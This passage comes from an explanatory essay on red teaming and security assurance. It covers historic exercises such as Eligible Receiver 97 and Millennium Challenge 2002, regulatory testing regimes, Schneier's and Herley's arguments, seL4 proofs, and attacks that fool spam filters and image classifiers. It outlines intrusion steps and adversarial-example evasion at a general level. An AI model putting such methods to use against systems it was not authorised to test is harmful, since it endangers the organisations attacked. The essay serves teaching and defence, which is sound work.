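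Tired of typing in their tests by hand, they wrote SATAN, a scanner that probed machines over a network and reported known weaknesses. Their plan to give it away on 5 April 1995 alarmed many people. Two days before the release, CERT published *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory based on a test version. Farmer had meanwhile lost a new job at Silicon Graphics. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column reported that the company fired him after coming under considerable pressure to discipline him. Farmer told Farrow that the company had offered to let him stay if he dropped the release, limited it to Silicon Graphics customers or turned SATAN into a product, and that he refused and left.

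Critics feared that SATAN would help people break into systems when they lacked the skill to do so alone. Farmer and Venema accepted that some readers of their paper would misuse it, but argued that intruders already shared these methods while busy administrators did not know them. The Independent noted that every flaw SATAN looked for was already public, though hard to find and collect. This supports both sides, because having the flaws collected in one tool saves work for attackers as well as defenders. The predicted disaster did not happen, but nobody seems to have measured whether SATAN prevented more break-ins than it caused. Later that month, CERT's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) warned that the first version of the tool could itself expose a password.

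Scanners made it easy to check thousands of machines for known mistakes, and they are still a routine part of security work. But a scanner finds only weaknesses that someone has already described, and it cannot test whether an employee would give away a password over the phone.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The National Security Agency's red team attacked live U.S. military networks in June 1997 as part of Eligible Receiver, the Joint Staff's annual surprise exercise. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the agency's director, had proposed the attack to convince senior officers that hackers could cripple their networks. Getting permission took Minihan a year, according to Kaplan (2016) in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*. The agency's lawyers relied on a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests if the defense secretary consented in writing.

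The lawyers barred the team from using the agency's secret tools, so it used commercial equipment and software. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reports that the team bought laptops at local shops, downloaded programs from the internet and could attack only unclassified government systems. Kaplan says the team had 25 members, and Minihan (1998), in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, told the Senate that the exercise took fewer than 30 people. The agency's lawyer had to approve every step. So few people knew about the exercise that security staff began investigating the lawyer for espionage because he was coming in at odd hours.

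After three and a half months of preparation, the team attacked on 9 June. The organisers had allowed two weeks for the exercise, with two more in reserve, but stopped it after four days. On the first day the team got into the National Military Command Center, which would send out the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, or one such as "12345". Team members searched rubbish bins for other passwords. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate held out longest, until a team member phoned, claimed to be from the Pentagon's computer department, and asked for the password. In most systems the team left only a marker, but in some it deleted files, sent false emails and altered messages. The team also intercepted a message in which an officer told his commander, "I don't trust my command-control".

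John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense that summer, recalled in FRONTLINE's *John Hamre* (2003) that for the first three days the players did not believe they were under cyber attack. He put the team's success rate at a tenth of one percent, but that was enough because full control of one machine can open the whole network.

#### Disputed results

Some accounts exaggerate the result. Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the entire defence establishment's network. Slayton points out that, according to the team's own targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, a marine in the Pacific kept the team out of one important target by noticing the intrusion and changing his firewall. Abernethy also said that the intrusion-detection software had worked well, but that reports of its alerts arrived two weeks late.

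Whether the team broke into the power grid is less certain. The Los Angeles Times reported that the team had penetrated computers controlling electricity in several cities. Kaplan says this part was a tabletop game, and Hamre guessed that the team had only made a theoretical argument. Kaplan and Hamre are more convincing because the newspaper also reported that the rules limited the team to government systems, and private companies run most of the American grid. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes a scholar who called the exercise "a myth that functions even without proof".

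Documents released later also describe mock hostage-taking and a hijacked ship. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) thinks role-players really seized the ship at sea but describes the slides about it as "relating entirely fictional events", so the hijacking may have happened mostly on paper.

#### What changed afterwards

Technical repairs began quickly. The briefing slides *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, from that summer, report that the agency had passed 80 percent of its list of weaknesses to the office that ran the Defense Department's networks, and that the Joint Staff planned to test the fixes in later exercises.

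Deciding who should be responsible was harder. Hamre asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and found that nobody was. In February 1998, while officials were still working this out, two California teenagers, with help from an 18-year-old in Israel, broke into military computers through a known flaw. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the break-ins confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. In December 1998 the department created a joint task force for network defence, which became part of US Cyber Command after several reorganisations.

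The task force did not address all the problems the red team had found. Slayton quotes a 1998 Air Force paper that said the armed services had "strongly resisted" giving the task force responsibility for preventing intrusions, which included looking for weaknesses and running red teams. Officers considered fighting off an intruder to be warfare but saw password management as maintenance. Yet the red team had succeeded largely because of bad passwords and careless staff. In October 1999 the task force's commander, John Campbell, told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that coordination had improved since 1997, though he did not yet have the results of the follow-up exercise he had just run.

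### Millennium Challenge 2002

Another part of the military reacted very differently to an embarrassing result in 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an experiment that combined live troops with computer simulation and involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. Congress had ordered the experiment, and the command wanted to use it to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the Red force, which defended a fictional country in the Persian Gulf.

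Van Riper expected Blue to strike first, so he attacked before it could. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, so Blue had no radio traffic to intercept, and launched missiles and small boats at the fleet. In the simulation, this sank at least 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, though accounts differ on the exact number. The organisers put the ships back and continued. Van Riper said that they then told Red to leave air-defence equipment where Blue could destroy it, and forbade Red to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. When he found that the organisers were overriding his orders to his own staff, he gave up command of Red.

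The command's leaders denied rigging anything. They said the exercise was an experiment with several parts, and that the live troops could use their training areas for only a limited time. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that it made sense to revive a force killed on the first day because it would learn nothing by sitting idle for the next 13.

That is a good reason for refloating the ships, but it doesn't justify the later restrictions on Red, because the command meant to use the outcome as evidence that its ideas worked. Van Riper objected on similar grounds. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a memo dated 12 August 2002 and partly declassified in 2024, discusses limits on Red's free play that could affect "evaluation of the concepts". In its final report, the command largely conceded Van Riper's point, acknowledging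 that the organisers had constrained Red until the ending was scripted and a Blue victory assured. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, a member of the Red team and a colleague write that the command's credibility never recovered.

### Why red teams fail

In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board task force concluded that the Pentagon used red teams too little and often used them badly. It listed several ways they fail. A team may not take the job seriously. It may lose its independence and start to protect the organisation it is supposed to challenge. It may work so far from decision-makers that nobody listens, or have so little contact with the blue team that it seems like just another outside critic. It may also leak its findings and lose officials' trust.

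A red team needs to be close enough to senior officials to influence them, but not so close that it tells them what they want to hear. The board proposed a senior protector for the team and a culture that tolerates criticism. Minihan had protected the NSA's team in 1997, but even he cut the line in its briefing that said the team had cracked the password of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

### How a modern exercise runs

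Suppose a bank hires a red team to find out whether a criminal could send money out through its payment system. The team tries to reach the point where it could release a false payment, without releasing one. A few people at the bank, called the control group, know about the exercise, but the security staff do not.

The control group and the team first write rules of engagement that specify which systems the team may attack, which methods it must not use, how it will protect any customer data it sees, and whom to call if something breaks. Members who enter a building carry a signed letter of permission, and the signer's authority matters. In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse because he disputed the right of the state's court administration, which had hired them, to authorise the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

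The team then spends some weeks on reconnaissance. Job advertisements may show what software the bank uses, and social media may show who works in payments and which suppliers they deal with. To get in, the team might send an employee a deceptive email, use an unpatched flaw in a web server, or walk in behind someone with a pass. If these attempts fail, the control group may let the team start from an ordinary employee's computer. Like refloating the ships, this is a fair concession, because otherwise the bank would learn nothing about its internal defences. But the report has to say that the team got help.

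An ordinary employee's computer usually cannot send large payments, so the team looks for passwords and excessive permissions that give access to other machines. It moves slowly to avoid setting off alarms. This part tests the defenders most, because every move gives them a chance to catch the intruder. Once the team reaches the payment system, it stops after collecting proof, such as a screenshot of a payment ready for approval.

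Afterwards, the red team and the defenders compare records. The red team has logged the time of each action, and the defenders check what their systems recorded and whether anyone responded. The comparison shows delays like the two weeks in Eligible Receiver. The two sides often repeat some of the attacks together and adjust the defences as they go, a practice called purple teaming.

If the team never reached the payment system, the bank also needs to know which methods the rules prohibited, since a real criminal could use them.

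### MITRE ATT&CK

Reviews of this kind are easier when both sides describe an attack in the same words. In 2013 MITRE, the non-profit company that had supported the attack on Multics, began compiling a shared vocabulary while staging attacks on part of its own network to see whether defenders could spot an intruder already inside. It published the vocabulary in 2015 as ATT&CK, short for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge.

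ATT&CK is a free catalogue of what real attackers have done. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The entry for each technique lists groups known to have used it and ways to detect it. The first public version had 96 techniques under nine tactics, and a revision in 2020 brought the tactics for company networks to 14 by adding what attackers do before they break in.

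A red team can use the catalogue to imitate a particular criminal group, and the defenders can record which of that group's techniques they caught. This makes exercises easier to compare from year to year, but it also encourages people to treat the catalogue as a checklist. Attackers can carry out one technique in many ways, so defenders who catch one version may miss others, and the catalogue leaves out techniques that nobody has reported yet. Red teams that use it still face Bloomfield's choice between copying a known enemy and playing freely.

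### Testing required by financial regulators

Most organisations can choose whether to hire a red team, but large financial firms increasingly have to hire one, because a failure at one bank or clearing house can stop payments at many others.

The Bank of England started CBEST in 2014. Before each test, a specialist company studies which attackers threaten the firm being tested and how they work, and the red team bases its attack on that research. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it, so some European firms faced demanding tests while others faced none.

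The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has legally required selected firms to run such tests since January 2025. The tests must cover important functions on live systems. Detailed rules that took effect in July 2025 require at least 12 weeks of active attack, followed by a purple-team exercise. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA, so authorities now use it as a guide for carrying out the required tests.

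As of 2026, the requirements are as follows.

| | Who must be tested | How often | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST (UK) | Firms that the regulators select, mainly those important to the financial system | When the regulators ask; the law sets no interval | Accredited outside companies, one for research on attackers and one for the attack |
| TIBER-EU | Firms that the authorities select; the framework itself creates no legal duty | DORA's interval, where DORA applies | Outside researchers, and testers who meet DORA's conditions |
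| DORA (EU) | Firms that the authorities identify, including the most important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories; the smallest firms are exempt | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | Outside researchers, and either outside testers or approved in-house ones |

The Defense Science Board had warned that a team inside an organisation can come to protect it, and DORA restricts in-house testers for that reason. A firm that uses its own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders.

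Requiring a test by law does not guarantee a good one, because a firm that chooses its own testers may prefer an undemanding team. This is one reason the authorities oversee each exercise and approve its scope. The Bank of England publishes summaries of what CBEST teams find, without naming the firms. The findings still include poorly protected passwords and staff who can be talked into helping an intruder.

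## Why failed attacks are the main evidence of security

If a bank's red team tries and fails to reach the payment system, the bank has some evidence that the system is safe. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long argued that failed attacks like this are the main reason to trust a security system. He first made the argument about ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it, and later applied it to security in general.

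### Schneier's argument

Schneier never set the argument out in one place, but several short texts add up to this:

1. Ordinary use shows whether a system works, and almost nothing about whether an attacker can defeat it.
2. Designers who fail to break their own system have learned little, because anyone can design something too hard for themselves to break.
3. Other capable people may notice what the designer missed, and their chances improve with skill and time.
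4. Confidence in a system should therefore depend on how hard capable people have tried to break it and failed.

Schneier (1997), in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, compared a security product to a safe. The owner can check that the right combination opens it, but this does not show that a safecracker can't open it without the combination. Schneier (1999), in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, went further, writing that no amount of functional testing could ever uncover a security flaw. That is an exaggeration, since testers sometimes find by chance a crash that an attacker could exploit. Schneier borrowed the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson's description of security engineering as "programming Satan's computer" to distinguish deliberate faults from chance ones.

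The point about designers predates electronic computers. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical ones, wrote in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering believes "that he is able to construct a cipher which nobody else can decipher". The historian David Kahn made a similar remark in *The Codebreakers* about intelligent people who thought they could invent an unbreakable cipher if they only tried. Schneier quoted both men in a 2011 blog post, *Schneier's Law*, and explained that they had described overconfidence, while he was objecting to a bad inference, in which people treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that nobody else can break it.

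A reader of the post gave the example of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP. In college, Zimmermann invented a cipher that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

Schneier advises asking anyone who offers a new security system, "Who the hell are you?", and then what they have broken. A designer who has broken other people's systems knows more about how systems fail, so their failure to find a flaw in their own system is stronger evidence that it is secure.

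### What a failed attack is worth

Schneier's texts seem to disagree about how much attackers can prove. He wrote that years of analysis by the best cryptographers is "the only way to prove" that others cannot break a cipher. But in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) wrote that a standard security review "can only prove insecurity; it can never prove security". Karger and Schell had reached the same conclusion about tiger teams in 1974.

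The two statements are compatible if "prove" means "test" in the first and "establish beyond doubt" in the second. Years of failed attacks are strong evidence of security, but they don't establish it beyond doubt. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the attackers were to find a flaw if there was one.

Let q be the chance, before an attack, that a system has a serious flaw, and let d be the chance that the attack would find it. If the attack fails, the chance that the system is flawed becomes

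q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of new ciphers are flawed. If a brief review would catch 30 percent of flawed ciphers, passing it lowers the chance that a cipher is flawed only to about 86 percent. If years of expert work would catch 99 percent of them, surviving that work lowers the chance to about 8 percent. The chance reaches zero only if the attackers would have found every possible flaw, and nobody can know that.

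One of Schneier's clients had no training in cryptography but wanted his own cipher. Schneier's company, Counterpane, broke the first version in a day and the second in two days, and then broke the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was satisfied. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than before, because he now had a cipher without obvious flaws and a written report that experts had failed to break it. The three broken versions were a reason to expect a flaw in the fourth, and 40 hours were too few to remove that suspicion. Each repair had also fixed the kind of flaw that a quick review finds, so passing another quick review would be even weaker evidence of security.

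Schneier credited repeated breaking and fixing with producing most good ciphers, provided that many people take part over a long time. He contrasted the client's 40 hours with the hundreds of thousands of hours that cryptographers had spent on DES, then the American encryption standard.

Testers can get a rough estimate of d by planting flaws. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of the 2008 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson gives the example of a program with 100 planted errors. If a tester finds 70 of them plus 70 unplanted errors, about 30 unplanted errors probably remain. Anderson warns that the real number is almost always higher, because the estimate assumes that real errors are no harder to find than planted ones. Karger and Schell planted a trap door in Multics that opened only for a secret 72-bit key, so d was close to zero for anyone testing the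 system from outside.

Someone reading a report of a failed attack can judge d from four things:

- **Skill.** Irvine, in *Security*, a 2000 paper on the limits of testing, wrote that the assurance from a penetration test is directly proportional to the team's expertise. The members need to know both how to attack and how to use the particular system.
- **Effort.** The hours matter, and so does the motive. Anderson argues in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), the equivalent chapter of a later edition, that reviews by people who want a system to pass are essentially useless. He prefers arrangements like one at IBM, where teams in New York and North Carolina competed to break each other's cryptography.
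- **Access.** In Schneier (1999), in *Security in the Real World*, a conference talk, he said that he never tested a product without its source code and design documents. A team that lacks them spends its paid hours working out how the product functions.
- **Time.** Attackers improve, so an old result loses value. Anderson describes laboratories that certified locks for resisting ten minutes of picking and did not test them against bumping, a technique that later became a serious threat.

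Changes to a product also make old results less useful. Schneier warned that people can learn little about version 1.1 from a review of version 1.0. A cipher has an advantage because its design can stay the same for decades while failed attacks accumulate.

### The AES contest

The best example of strong evidence from failed attacks is the contest to choose DES's replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how the US standards body NIST started the contest in 1997, accepted 15 candidate ciphers in 1998, published them, and asked cryptographers around the world to analyse them.

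The attackers had full access to the designs and, by the end, had spent more than two years with them. Many were also competitors, who could improve their own chances by breaking a rival's cipher. Schneier and his colleagues had entered a cipher called Twofish. In his June 1999 talk, he reported that cryptographers had already broken four of the 15 entries, one of them during the questions after its designers presented it.

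Those successes made the failures more informative because they showed that the attackers could find flaws in ciphers that serious designers had thought good enough to submit. When the same community failed to break the other candidates, the most likely explanation was that those ciphers were harder to break. When reviewers find no flaws in any product, their results don't show that they are able to find them.

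Nearly 200 researchers met in Rome in March 1999 to discuss the candidates, according to Dworkin (1999). *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a 2021 history, reports a poll of those attending. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while Frog and LOKI97 each got one in favour and 86 against. The five ciphers with the best margins became NIST's finalists later that year. NIST had also received 28 papers of comments, and found no significant vulnerabilities in any finalist. Schneier had noticed that all five leading ciphers came from teams with experienced codebreakers, but he added that nobody trusted the ciphers yet and that cryptographers needed a couple more years to study them.

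An attack can be useful even if it breaks only part of a cipher. A cipher of this kind scrambles the message in repeated rounds, and cryptographers usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds. By 2000, their best attacks on Rijndael with its shortest key reached seven of its ten rounds. The number of unbroken rounds gives a rough safety margin, which is more informative than knowing only that the full cipher is unbroken. But cryptographers disagreed about how to compare the margins of very different designs. Since nobody had broken any of the finalists, NIST also had to consider speed and ease of use, and it chose Rijndael.

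Attacks on AES continued after the contest ended. When NIST's *Review of the AES* appeared in 2021, the best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key still took about a quarter of the work of trying every key, far more than any computer could do. By then AES had gone unbroken for two decades, even though anyone who broke it would have become famous. This was evidence that the cipher was secure, but not that every program using it was. By 2005 researchers could recover keys from some programs by timing them, without finding any weakness in the cipher.

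Even in a public contest, experts can miss a flaw that a better attacker could find. HAWK, a candidate for a later NIST standard, had survived two years of expert review when an AI model found a serious weakness in it in 2026.

### Herley's argument about unfalsifiable claims

Attack testing is also limited in what it can teach defenders about the defences they add in response to it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues from the same asymmetry as Schneier. No observation can show that a system is secure, because security includes what will happen in the future.

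A single correct guess would refute the claim that a random password of 40 characters is enough to stop an attacker from guessing it. Refuting the claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be safe would require finding a shorter password that is safe, and nobody can observe that a password will never be compromised. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but someone who believes the rule can always reply that the attack has not happened yet.

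Herley uses X for the set of systems that have some defence and Y for the set that will avoid a bad outcome. If the defence is necessary, every system in Y is also in X. Disproving this requires finding a system in Y that lacks the defence, but no one can ever identify a member of Y. If the defence is sufficient, every system in X is also in Y, and one successful attack on a system in X disproves this.

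Defences can therefore only accumulate, since new attacks prompt more of them and a lack of attacks doesn't show that any can be removed. Herley points out that following the standard advice to use a different password for every account could mean memorising 4,525 random bits for 100 accounts, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. Separate passwords are sufficient to stop a theft at one site from affecting another, but people had come to treat them as necessary everywhere, even when that was impossible.

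The claim that a rule "improves" security, rather than "achieves" it, is still hard to test. If people who follow the rule suffer as many break-ins as people who ignore it, the rule may be useless, or it may be like a lifeboat and matter only in an emergency that has not happened yet. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether the rule makes a difference.

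Herley's remedy is to state in advance when a defence should produce a visible benefit, and to accept that it has failed if the benefit does not appear. A red team can make this practical by supplying the attack, so that a company does not have to wait years for a criminal to try it. The team can try the same attack with the defence switched on and then off. The result applies only to similar attacks, but if the defence makes no difference to them, the company has a reason to drop it.

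Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He agreed that cryptographers can say only that many clever people have spent many hours trying to break a cipher and failed, and don't know what someone cleverer might do with more time. He also agreed that it is easier to argue for adding four rounds to a cipher, or for making air passengers take off their shoes, than to argue the reverse. But he thought people can still estimate what different defences cost and achieve, and choose among them, even if this is "more of an art than a science".

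Herley replied in the comments that he agreed about comparing costs and results, but worried that someone can always defend a useless measure by imagining "a sufficiently motivated attacker". This seems right, and it leaves little disagreement between him and Schneier. Schneier's comparisons work only if people say what result would count against a defence, as Herley asks.

### What 3,000 failed attacks show

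It is tempting to measure security by counting failed attacks. Suppose that each attempt is an independent random trial with the same chance p of breaking the system. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

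p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 failed attacks in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 0.1 percent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than 0.1 percent, the chance of that many failures in a row would have been less than 5 percent.

An attack success rate of 0.1 percent is not very reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. At that rate, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 3,000. If an online service received a million hostile requests a day, about 1,000 would succeed on average.

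The bound also depends on the attempts being random, but real attackers choose theirs. A tester who tried 3,000 random keys on the Multics trap door would almost certainly have failed every time, and could have correctly reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of random keys opened it. Karger and Schell, who knew the key, could still get in on the first attempt.

So the bound holds for random inputs but not for an attacker who knows or can work out which inputs to use. An attacker also learns from each failure, which random trials do not allow for. If an error message shows that half of an attack worked, the next attempt can concentrate on the other half.

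A human red team may make 3,000 attempts that are all variations on 30 ideas. If every variation on an idea fails for the same reason, the team has run closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10 percent. Even that bound assumes that the next attacker will draw on the same stock of ideas.

Hours of work are probably a better measure than attempts. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment at Chalmers University in Sweden in which students tried to break into a system. The time to a break-in seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. If another system were equally weak, similar students would have about a 5 percent chance of working for 12 hours without success, so 12 hours of failure would suggest that the other system was stronger, at least against students. Its strength against professionals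 would need a separate test.

### Anderson's attacker and tester

For a large program, a defender can do far more testing than any attacker and still lose. Anderson showed this with a simple calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard*, first published in 2001. In the example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker named Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the army's computers, has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year.

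The million bugs together appear at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is also about 1 percent.

In the 2001 paper, Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. Both figures are ten times too high for the hours stated. Anderson corrected them in 2008, and in 2020 he gave both sides more time.

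| Version | Attacker's hours a year | Defender's hours a year | Defender's bugs, as printed | Defender's bugs, recalculated | Chance of having found a given bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2008 | 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2020 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100,000 | about 100,000 | about 10% |

In the 2001 version, Anderson also wrote, incorrectly, that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years. At ten million hours a year, his chance by then would be only about 10 percent. The 2008 version repeats the claim but raises the effort to 100 million hours a year, which brings the chance after ten years to about 63 percent.

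The mistakes do not affect the conclusion, and the corrected figures make the defender's position worse. In the 2020 version, the attacker finds ten bugs in a year, and the chance that the defender has found all ten is about one in ten billion.

Anderson considered several possible solutions. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, the attacker can make up for it with about 100 helpers. Many bugs may have the same cause, so one change to programmers' tools could remove them together. This helps a good deal, though Anderson noted that new kinds of bug keep appearing. The best solution he found was to make the critical part small enough for someone to find all its bugs. By 2020 he also favoured watching for attacks and repairing flaws quickly.

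The calculation assumes that both sides search at random. Anderson acknowledged in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that real testers concentrate on particular places, such as recently added code. If Brian and Paddy look in the same places, Brian is more likely to find Paddy's bug than calculated. But Anderson also observed that when one tester can find no more bugs in a program, a second often finds several quickly. People evidently search differently, which favours an attacker who thinks unlike the defender.

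Schneier's argument is much stronger for a cipher than for a large operating system. Thousands of cryptographers can study every part of a short, unchanging design, so their failure to break it is good evidence that it is secure. A red team that fails to break a product with millions of lines of code may have missed nearly all its flaws.

### The case for proof

The strongest alternative to attack testing is formal verification, or mathematical proof. Schneier wrote in 1997 that science alone cannot prove security. The best reason to think his claim is too broad is the seL4 kernel, whose developers completed their main proof in 2009.

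A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a very small kernel, much like the kind the designers of the reference monitor had asked for in the 1970s. According to *seL4*, the developers' paper, it had 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions.

The developers first wrote a specification in formal logic that states exactly what the kernel should do in response to each request. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, using a program called a proof assistant to check every step. A later proof shows that, in some versions, the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler. This addresses the concern Karger and Schell had raised about compiler trap doors. Another proof shows that the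 specification prevents one program from changing another's data or reading its secrets without permission.

Unlike any number of failed attacks, these proofs rule out whole classes of error, including the overflows that attackers have used for decades to take over programs. seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code. People have found errors in kernel versions that the proof does not cover, and in unverified parts of the versions it does cover.

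The proof's assumptions appear in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and each suggests where an attacker might look.

| What the proof assumes | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct | Exploit a mistake in the code that switches between a program and the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Exploit a processor fault or tamper with the machine |
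| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | Exploit an error made before the verified code takes over |
| Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | Take over a device or its driver and overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every way for secrets to leak | Work out secrets from how long operations take |

The security proofs also hold only if whoever builds the system sets access rights properly. If a builder gives one program permission to change another's data, the kernel will correctly allow the change. The proofs do not cover the programs that run on the kernel, or an employee who gives a password to a stranger over the telephone.

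Schneier said in his June 1999 talk that if a system had a valid proof, he would attack the proof's assumptions rather than its logic. American codebreakers had read Soviet messages this way. The Soviet Union used one-time pads, which are provably unbreakable if each key is random and used only once, but it reused some keys.

A similar case arose in the AES contest, where the designers of one candidate, DFC, offered a proof that part of the cipher resisted certain kinds of attack. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* notes that other cryptographers then attacked weakened versions of DFC by methods outside the proof's mathematical model. The designers conceded that the cipher also had to be secure without the part the proof covered, but maintained that the proof added value.

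Herley's distinction between claims helps to show which mistaken assumptions in a proof an attack can reveal. Some assumptions are about what an attacker cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. A successful attack exposes a mistake of that kind. Others are about what an attacker can do, such as obtain a file of scrambled passwords. If that assumption is too pessimistic, nothing will ever reveal it, and the designers will have guarded against a danger that did not exist. For a kernel, most of this wasted effort happens once, when the developers write the proof. Herley considers that less serious than a needless rule that billions of people have to follow every day.

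Tests have supported proofs in practice as well. *The HACMS program*, a paper about an American military research programme on formal methods, describes an attempt to find errors in compilers by giving them large numbers of random programs. The researchers found 325 bugs in various C compilers. In CompCert, a compiler that came with a proof, they found bugs only in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in CompCert's verified middle part, though they had found errors in that part of every other compiler. Even seL4's developers, who advocate proof, cite this failed search as evidence that such proofs work.

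A proof is better evidence than failed attacks about the property it covers. Attacks are still the main way to learn whether the proof's assumptions hold and whether the property was the right one to prove. Most systems have no such proof. Anderson wrote in 2008 that the highest official security ratings, which demanded formal methods, were practical only for fairly small and simple products. Software with millions of lines of code usually changes too fast for anyone to prove much about it.

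A proof also needs an exact specification. The seL4 developers could write one because a kernel has a limited set of operations and clear rules about who may use them. Nobody can state in formal logic which emails are unwanted, so spam filter developers had to learn their filters' weaknesses from attackers.

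## Attacks on spam filters and image classifiers, 2004 to 2020

A spam filter that learns from examples contains no written rule for what counts as spam. Its developer supplies messages that people have already sorted, and the program counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. The standard type in the early 2000s, called naive Bayes, scored a new message by adding up the evidence from its words:

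score = log [P(spam) / P(ordinary)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary)]

The filter blocked any message whose score passed a threshold. Words like "free" raised the score, and words common in legitimate mail lowered it. Spammers soon learned to keep the sales pitch and add enough harmless words to bring the score below the threshold.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer. They calculated the smallest changes that would get each message through, and tried them on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The researchers then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best move. It missed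 only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated spammer was still attacking the old filter. When the two sides took turns adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they were useful again.

Dalvi and colleagues had also assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called such perfect knowledge unrealistic and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it. When researchers moved on to images, they mainly disagreed about what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows about the newest defence.

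### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the brightness and colour values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Since about 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose parameters the developer sets by training on labelled pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make such a network misread almost any picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. If x is the picture, f the network and d the change, the attacker's problem is to

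find a small d such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures adversarial examples. One network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though they still looked like the originals to a person.

Random noise does far less harm than deliberate changes. The researchers added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still identified 51 percent correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A developer who tested the network only with random noise would have thought it very robust.

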